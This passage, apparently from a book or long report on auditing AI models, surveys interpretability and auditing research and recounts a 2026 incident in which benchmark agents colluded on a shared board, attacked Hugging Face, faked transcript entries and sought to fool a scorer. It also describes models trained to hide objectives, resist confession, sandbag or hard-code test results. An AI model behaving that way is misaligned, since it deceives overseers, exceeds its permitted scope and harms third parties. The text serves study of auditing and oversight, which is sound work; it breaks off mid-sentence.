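Franco and colleagues propose choosing the most typical circuit in each family to represent it. An auditor would then not have to trace every application, provided the families are distinct. A bank's model might process applications differently depending on whether they are in German or English, or whether the form lists debts before income. A circuit averaged over all these applications could describe a mechanism that the model did not use for any applicant.

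### Which problems grow with size

Superposition, redundancy and rival explanations can all occur in small models. Two neurons are enough for superposition, and two components are enough for redundancy in the form of an OR gate. But the number of rival explanations rises quickly as networks grow. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search, and no network had exactly one labelled circuit.

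Extending that curve to language models is risky. In the same experiments, networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more than four tasks. Nobody can count all the explanations of a large model, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

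Feature splitting depends on the size of the dictionary, not the model, but larger models probably need larger dictionaries. The evidence shows that self-repair occurs in models of various sizes, but not that it increases steadily with model size. The prompt families were least distinct in the largest of the three models Franco and colleagues tested, but those models also differ in design and training, so size may not be the reason.

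## What each kind of access has let auditors find

An auditor can often detect a fault in a model without being able to trace its cause. A test might show that the bank's model gave a false reason for refusing the loan, but not which part of the model produced the falsehood or what in its training led to it. Most experiments that compare levels of access measure detection, so they are good evidence on whether inside access helps auditors find faults, but much weaker evidence on whether it helps explain them.

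### More access or more queries

Goyal and colleagues compared three things an auditor might ask for: more access, more queries and more computing power. The auditor in their experiments was a probe, a small neural network that learns to audit from labelled examples. At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the model's answer. At the next, it also gets the score behind the answer or, for language models, a summary of the word probabilities. Higher levels add the activations of one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers tested combinations of access, queries and probe size, running each combination 64 times.

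The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The targets were 1,650 tiny classifiers with five inputs and 56 hidden neurons each. A larger probe reduced the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

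Sampling error explains most of this. Suppose an auditor compares the approval rates of two groups of 50 applicants. The standard error of the difference can be as large as

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{50} + \frac{0.25}{50}} = 0.10$$

With 5,000 applicants in each group, it is at most 0.01, which leaves little for the activations to add.

The second task was to catch a developer who sometimes falsifies answers by returning the model's response to a different application from the one the auditor submitted. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to notice by choosing a similar application that got the opposite verdict with about the same confidence. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

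With the verdicts alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. "Approve" is a believable answer to almost any application, so the probe couldn't tell that it was wrong without already knowing the model. On average, the score behind the verdict added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. That last gain probably came from details of the application that later layers had discarded. Together, these gains bring the average AUROC to about 0.69, which is well above chance but not enough to accuse a bank of fraud. An auditor who held the weights wouldn't need the probe, because they could run the application through the model and compare the results.

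### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt either asked for an honest answer or told the model to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

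Access to one hidden layer made a large difference. With it, a probe trained on 100 transcripts had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Auditors may therefore need much less than full white-box access to detect this type of lie.

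How much access helps also depends on the model. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used only the text of the replies. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also an exception in that extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training examples. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new kinds, a model denied knowing something after a user stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under such pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral were at chance on this second kind, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47. More training transcripts usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and in some cases more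 access did too.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. The results for Llama fit this explanation, because the score fell least on a kind of lie whose system prompts can also contain such an instruction. If they are right, a probe could be accurate on its own benchmark and still miss a bank's model that gives false reasons without being told to. Even if the probe detected the lie, it wouldn't explain why the model lied.

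The results of these experiments may not generalise far. Two of the three tasks used classifiers far simpler than any language model, and the third drew its training lies from a single source. The probes could read activations but not change them, and the study did not test activation patching, fine-tuning or access to training data. Auditors might also learn more from the same access with another method.

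### Four teams and a hidden objective

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of human auditors to identify the objective.

The objective concerned reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The model was to give reward models whatever they liked, even if users did not want it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

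1. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. They fine-tuned it on answers that exploited these biases, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour and the concealment.
3. They trained it to withstand questioning. One of the supposed biases was that reward models punish any admission that flawed training affects a model's behaviour, so keeping the secret was itself part of the objective.

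Three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not. Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* lists the successful methods as interpreting activations, manipulating prompts and analysing the fine-tuning data.

The result is weak evidence that deeper access helps, because only one team had to rely on queries. If one of four equally able teams were to fail for an unrelated reason, there would be a one-in-four chance of it being that team. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result also doesn't show which mattered more.

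Some clues were also available without the weights. Having the model write the user's next message instead of a reply revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely revealed something in 11.4%. At that rate, 20 samples would have had about a 91% chance of producing at least one clue. But both methods require control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not give.

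In their replication on Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler training method. Neither trick worked on the finished model, and automated questioning almost never got it to confess. They then examined the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder (a dictionary of features like those used for attribution graphs) that another group had trained on the original Llama. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn was also active on the synthetic training documents and when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals or urged users to vote.

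That feature comes closer to a trace than anything else in the game, because it connects a set of odd habits with the documents the model learned them from. But the connection is a correlation, and the feature also responds to chemistry terms and writing about machine learning. The researchers already knew the secret when they searched, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

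### Automated auditors

A team that has learned the answer can't play again, so human games yield very few data points. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes a way round this, which is to let language models do the auditing. Anthropic built three agents:

- An investigator with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data played the same game as the human teams. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.
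- An evaluation agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher specified. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person still had to go through the suspicious transcripts.

The 42% is a share of attempts, though Techzine reported it as a share of hidden behaviours. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. It developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so success rates may be lower on other models.

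In a much broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that showed it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

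The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups and had one additional tool in 12 of them. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one of them correct. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 on each target.

Three of the tools change the format of the conversation. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, which was also one of the tricks in the game. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside the chat format. None of the three requires access to activations. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the technique, and the agent gets all the results at once.

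| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, and the worst result came from a white-box tool that adds a vector to the target model's activations to make the model more honest. Steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

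The other white-box tools were better. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

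Two cases show how much a tool's usefulness depends on the fault. On one model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it to the subject of regulation. It succeeded in 14 with an "activation oracle", a language model that describes activations in words, but in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion. In the other case, the target gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped, but with scaffolded user sampling the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

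The agent often failed to use evidence that the tools had found. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the agent audited a model that cheats at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Human auditors, or a stronger agent, might have learned more from the same clue, so these scores depend on this agent's skill as well as on the tools.

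This weakens the idea that white-box access always beats querying, but it does not refute the argument that black-box audits are too weak on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. *AuditBench* also leaves out searching the training data, which Anthropic's investigator had relied on along with interpretability. For interpretability, *AuditBench* used a sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama, whereas the team in the original game had one trained on the synthetic documents.

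### What training data adds

An auditor with the bank's fine-tuning data could search it for the postcode whose residents the model refuses. If the old decisions contain hundreds of refusals from that postcode, the auditor has a likely origin for the fault, which they could not have found directly in the weights or activations. To confirm it, the auditor could retrain the model without those decisions and see whether the refusals stop. Retraining is practical with a few thousand loan files, but not with the trillions of words on which a developer first trains a large model.

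Influence functions estimate the result of such an experiment without the retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example *z* on a query *z′*:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(\theta, z')^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta, z)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇*L* is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The Hessian *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, and so how far those weights would move if an example counted for less in training. A positive result means the model would predict the query worse without the example.

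A toy model with one weight illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts the same number, θ, for everyone, and its loss on a true value *x* is ½(θ − *x*)². Trained on the values 2, 4 and 9, it learns their average, 5. The gradient is 5 − 8 = −3 for a query with the value 8, and 5 − 9 = −4 for the training example 9. *H* is 1, so the influence is 12. Dividing by the three training examples gives an estimate that leaving out the 9 would raise the loss on the query by 4. Retraining on only 2 and 4 gives an average of 3 and raises the loss by 8, from 4.5 to 12.5. The estimate has the right sign but is half the actual size, because the formula approximates the effect of a tiny change and leaving out the 9 removes a third of the data.

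For a language model, the first difficulty is the amount of computing required. With 8 billion weights, *H* would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, making it too large to store or invert. Practical methods replace it with something simpler, but *Influcoder* (2026) notes that they still need a gradient for every example in the training pool. Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences, even though they worked with small models of the GPT-2 type, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computing. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on one GPU.

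The estimates may also miss the real cause. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Removing one example at a time can also overlook the effect of a group. If 100 documents state the same fact, the model may reproduce it just as well without any one of them, just as removing one of two duplicate parts from a network changes nothing.

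To test whether influence functions find the right examples, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as using "himself" or "herself" in a particular way. If only the first model learned the grammar, the removed sentences were the likely source, and a good method should rank them highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the subject and the method. In earlier work that they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another comparison they cite, ordinary keyword search did better at finding documents that state a fact.

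### Matching text to text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does not use gradients. It was built for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their full training data. The tool searches that data for passages that appear word for word in a model's reply. For the largest of these models, the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Because searching that much text from beginning to end would take far too long, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted like a dictionary by the words that follow it. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons. The tool finds the longest match from each point in the reply, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a reply of about 450 tokens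 takes 4.46 seconds on average. The server needs 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, but no GPU.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a match as a cause. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found documents containing the same words. The model may have learned the fact from those documents, from others that phrase it differently, or from both. Only retraining the model without the matching documents could settle the question. The tool would be useless for the loan decision, since the word "Refuse" must occur in a huge number of documents unrelated to lending.

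A real source can also fail to match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested *OLMoTrace* on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves only short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, *OLMoTrace* scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source.

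Text matching is fast enough for everyday use, but it only finds training text that may have contributed to an output. Influence functions are meant to estimate the causal effect of training data, but they still take a lot of computation and are unreliable at scale. Both methods require training data that most developers do not share.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Nearly all the success rates for auditing tools come from tests on faults that researchers planted, because someone has to know what the faults are to count the ones a tool misses. But planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more spread out.

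In another respect, planted faults could be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers trained the *AuditBench* models to resist confession. A bank's model that learned from old decisions to refuse applicants from one postcode has had no such training, so anyone who submitted two applications differing only in postcode would see the fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this easier case at Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company without hiding it, and raised no false alarm about two harmless models.

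The way researchers plant a fault affects auditors' success more than most of the tools do. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, a difference of 29 points. The best tool was 22.5 points better than chat alone. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Because results vary so much between two ways of planting the same 14 behaviours, no single figure can predict how often an auditor would find a natural fault, and the ranking of the tools might also change.

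Auditors have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic credits its red-teaming agent with uncovering several traits of its Claude 4 models, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which some conversations drifted. These findings show that the method can work on a real model, but nobody knows which traits it missed.

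## What outside investigators were given in 2026

In July 2026, outside investigators had a serious fault to study, one that nobody had planted. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, each agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

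OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

### Three people, six days, seven questions

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

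1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR's proposal also covered root causes. According to The Decoder, this meant asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address its causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

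The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It covered only June 26 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued compromising OpenAI's systems after July 13.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the report calls HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had extensive deployment records for HPIM but less than black-box access, because they could not prompt it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They received the agents' raw chains of thought and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers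 in some depth.

OpenAI also chose the transcripts for the first two visits, selecting about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was useful for studying the attackers, but it couldn't show what share of the agents on the board joined the attack, because it left out many that didn't. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board. This allowed the investigators to examine the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and the final report found that over 90% of them joined. The investigators learned only on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

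### More text than three people could read

The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six days, each investigator would have had to get through almost 3,900 a day, or about eight a minute for eight hours. Many of the messages and files made little sense without context.

The transcripts were far longer. There were about 1,300, and many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, they would contain about a billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take a person 65,000 hours, or almost 40 years of full-time work.

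The investigators therefore had other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed these agents to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 1.3 billion tokens in under four minutes. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent in the attack submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description, an analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and concluded that the first might have made it sound too serious, since other agents on the board had approved the change. Greenblatt later wrote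 that such outputs were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The investigation also had an unusual conflict of interest, because the investigators were using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence and it had taken part in the attack. They found no case of it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have done the work in the time they had without the agents.

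### Records that the agents could alter

In this incident, some agents had developed a way to make the transcript show one command while they ran another, so investigators could not make the usual assumption that a logged command had run and produced the result shown. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such false entries. The entries investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out more skilful tampering, but if it had occurred, they would have expected to find some intermediate attempts too.

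To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had sent each one. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though that figure could be off by about five percentage points because the sample was small. Some gaps arose when an agent's working environment reset and erased its recent history. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

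OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it, so they could have edited or deleted messages. The investigators think this is unlikely because they saw no successful deletion and little reason for one. With a tamper-evident log that the agents could not access, the investigators could have determined whether it happened.

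### Which causes the records supported

The report's main causal claim is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The evidence for this is good. Early on, agents on the board found a way to work out the correct flags without solving their tasks. They did not submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Stealing answers would have left them with the same problem, whereas learning how the scorer worked might have helped them avoid disqualification.

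The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags. Their motive for the attack is visible only in the messages and the chains of thought, so someone who looked only at how the benchmark actually worked would have missed it.

On the seventh question, the report concludes that the benchmark contributed to the attack. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agent that started the main board had one of these tasks and posted its first message after concluding that the task was impossible. The records make this explanation plausible, but they can't show whether the attack would have happened without the impossible tasks. To test that, someone would have to run HPIM again with solvable tasks, or with impossible ones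 and no shared board.

These conclusions also depend on what the agents wrote, and a chain of thought can omit an influence, as the hint experiments showed. This is a greater concern for the agents' dispositions than for plans that took days and required many agents to coordinate, since the agents had to put much of those plans into words. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, then gave helping the other agents as a reason to join. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from the board. Investigating this was outside the agreed scope.

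The investigators also do not know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the redactions they mention.

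The investigators also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but they need the goodwill of the companies they investigate.

Even so, they could publish more freely than outsiders in some other work with OpenAI that year. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that included raw chains of thought. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the published account. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They saw internal code and documentation and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in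 pilot review*, they agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators and give them access like its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Under an arrangement Anthropic made in October, six METR staff have close to an employee's access, except to details of the models' architecture, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The lack of architectural details matters little for reading transcripts but more for tracing a computation, which requires knowing how the model's layers connect.

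OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce, like METR, evaluate AI models for safety risks, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability. Their terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | Subject | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
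| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, which is less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assignment comes closest to covering what the Hugging Face investigation left out. METR can query versions of the model saved during the run and read training transcripts and monitoring records, so it might see when a behaviour first appeared. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main task is to examine the computation inside the models, so it is the most likely to find mechanisms. However, its arrangement looks the least like an independent audit, and Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to contract work in his newsletter, thezvi.

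Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo insisted on the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project due to begin in early December. Transluce's staff will see raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers, so readers will know what it could not examine. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

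Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because HPIM was an internal-only model. Under the same terms, the public would have learned very little about the Hugging Face attack.

### Secrecy, security and the critics

Critics say that OpenAI broke Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. She argues that access to employees matters because they can tell an outsider what the outsider is missing. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with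 any employee the company has not approved in advance.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that three recently fired OpenAI safety researchers, who had worked closely on the METR report, argue that these rules make it easy for the company to hide things. He adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

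OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. These concerns are real, because an assessor who learns how a company trains its best model could take that knowledge to a competitor. Outside testing can also go wrong. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two external testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of a test. But the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own tests, so keeping models in-house is not enough to contain them.

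Secrecy is a better reason to control what assessors publish or take away than to control whom they talk to. A company that gives an assessor access to unreleased models and raw reasoning has already shared some of its most sensitive material.

### Deep access without releasing the weights

The simplest way to protect a model's weights during an audit is to have the auditor work on site. In the summer's monitoring review, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. This makes files hard to copy, but researchers can still remember what they saw, so OpenAI's protocols for the new assessors also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

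An auditor can also work remotely if the developer runs the auditor's procedures and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and it is enough for activation patching. But the developer can then see every test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator needs privacy too, and considers hardware and cryptography as ways to protect both sides.

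A secure enclave is a hardware solution. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only certain results, such as the approval rates for two groups of applicants.
2. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program it has loaded, and both sides check that it is the right one.
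3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test cases. Each gives the decryption key only to the enclave.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cryptography can avoid this by splitting each secret number into random parts and giving the parts to different computers. Suppose the developer's number is 20 and the auditor's is 5. The developer splits 20 into 13 and 7, and the auditor splits 5 into −4 and 9. One computer adds 13 and −4 to get 9, the other adds 7 and 9 to get 16, and the two results add up to 25. Neither computer receives 20 or 5. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange extra data, and a large language model needs billions of multiplications per token, so this method is far slower than an enclave.

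Both techniques suit a test that people can specify in advance, but in an investigation each finding suggests new questions. Wijk and colleagues revised their report substantially after each return visit, as they got more data and learned what to look for. They also relied on conversations with staff, which an enclave cannot replace.

### What the law compels

OpenAI and Anthropic granted all this access voluntarily. OpenAI presents its new programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but that accord is not legally binding.

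Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can fine a provider that refuses.

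The Act does not cover research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so the Commission would probably have a stronger claim to examine GPT-5.6 Sol than HPIM, even though HPIM accounted for most of the attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the AI Act and Californian law, also applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

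California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
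- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The reports on the Hugging Face attack mention no deaths or injuries, so the fourth kind seems the closest fit. Some agents falsified records during a test that was not designed to provoke deception. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, not people, and lawyers could dispute whether this counts as deceiving the developer. Even if the definition applies, it triggers a duty to report but gives outside investigators no right to examine the model.

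Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Until then, courts may obtain more than auditors can. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents that Wijk and colleagues could only request.

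## Systems built to be easier to trace

Even if a court obtained every document and every weight, the numbers inside the bank's language model would still have no labels. The bank could avoid this problem by using a system designed so that people can read its steps.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that need no separate explanation instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation fitted to a black box can't match it in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If an explanation of a bank's lending model matches the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for one in ten, and applicants don't know whether they are among them.

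The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data arranged in columns with meaningful names, such as income and debts. One piece of evidence is a rival to COMPAS, the risk tool with more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from Florida court data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
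2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising

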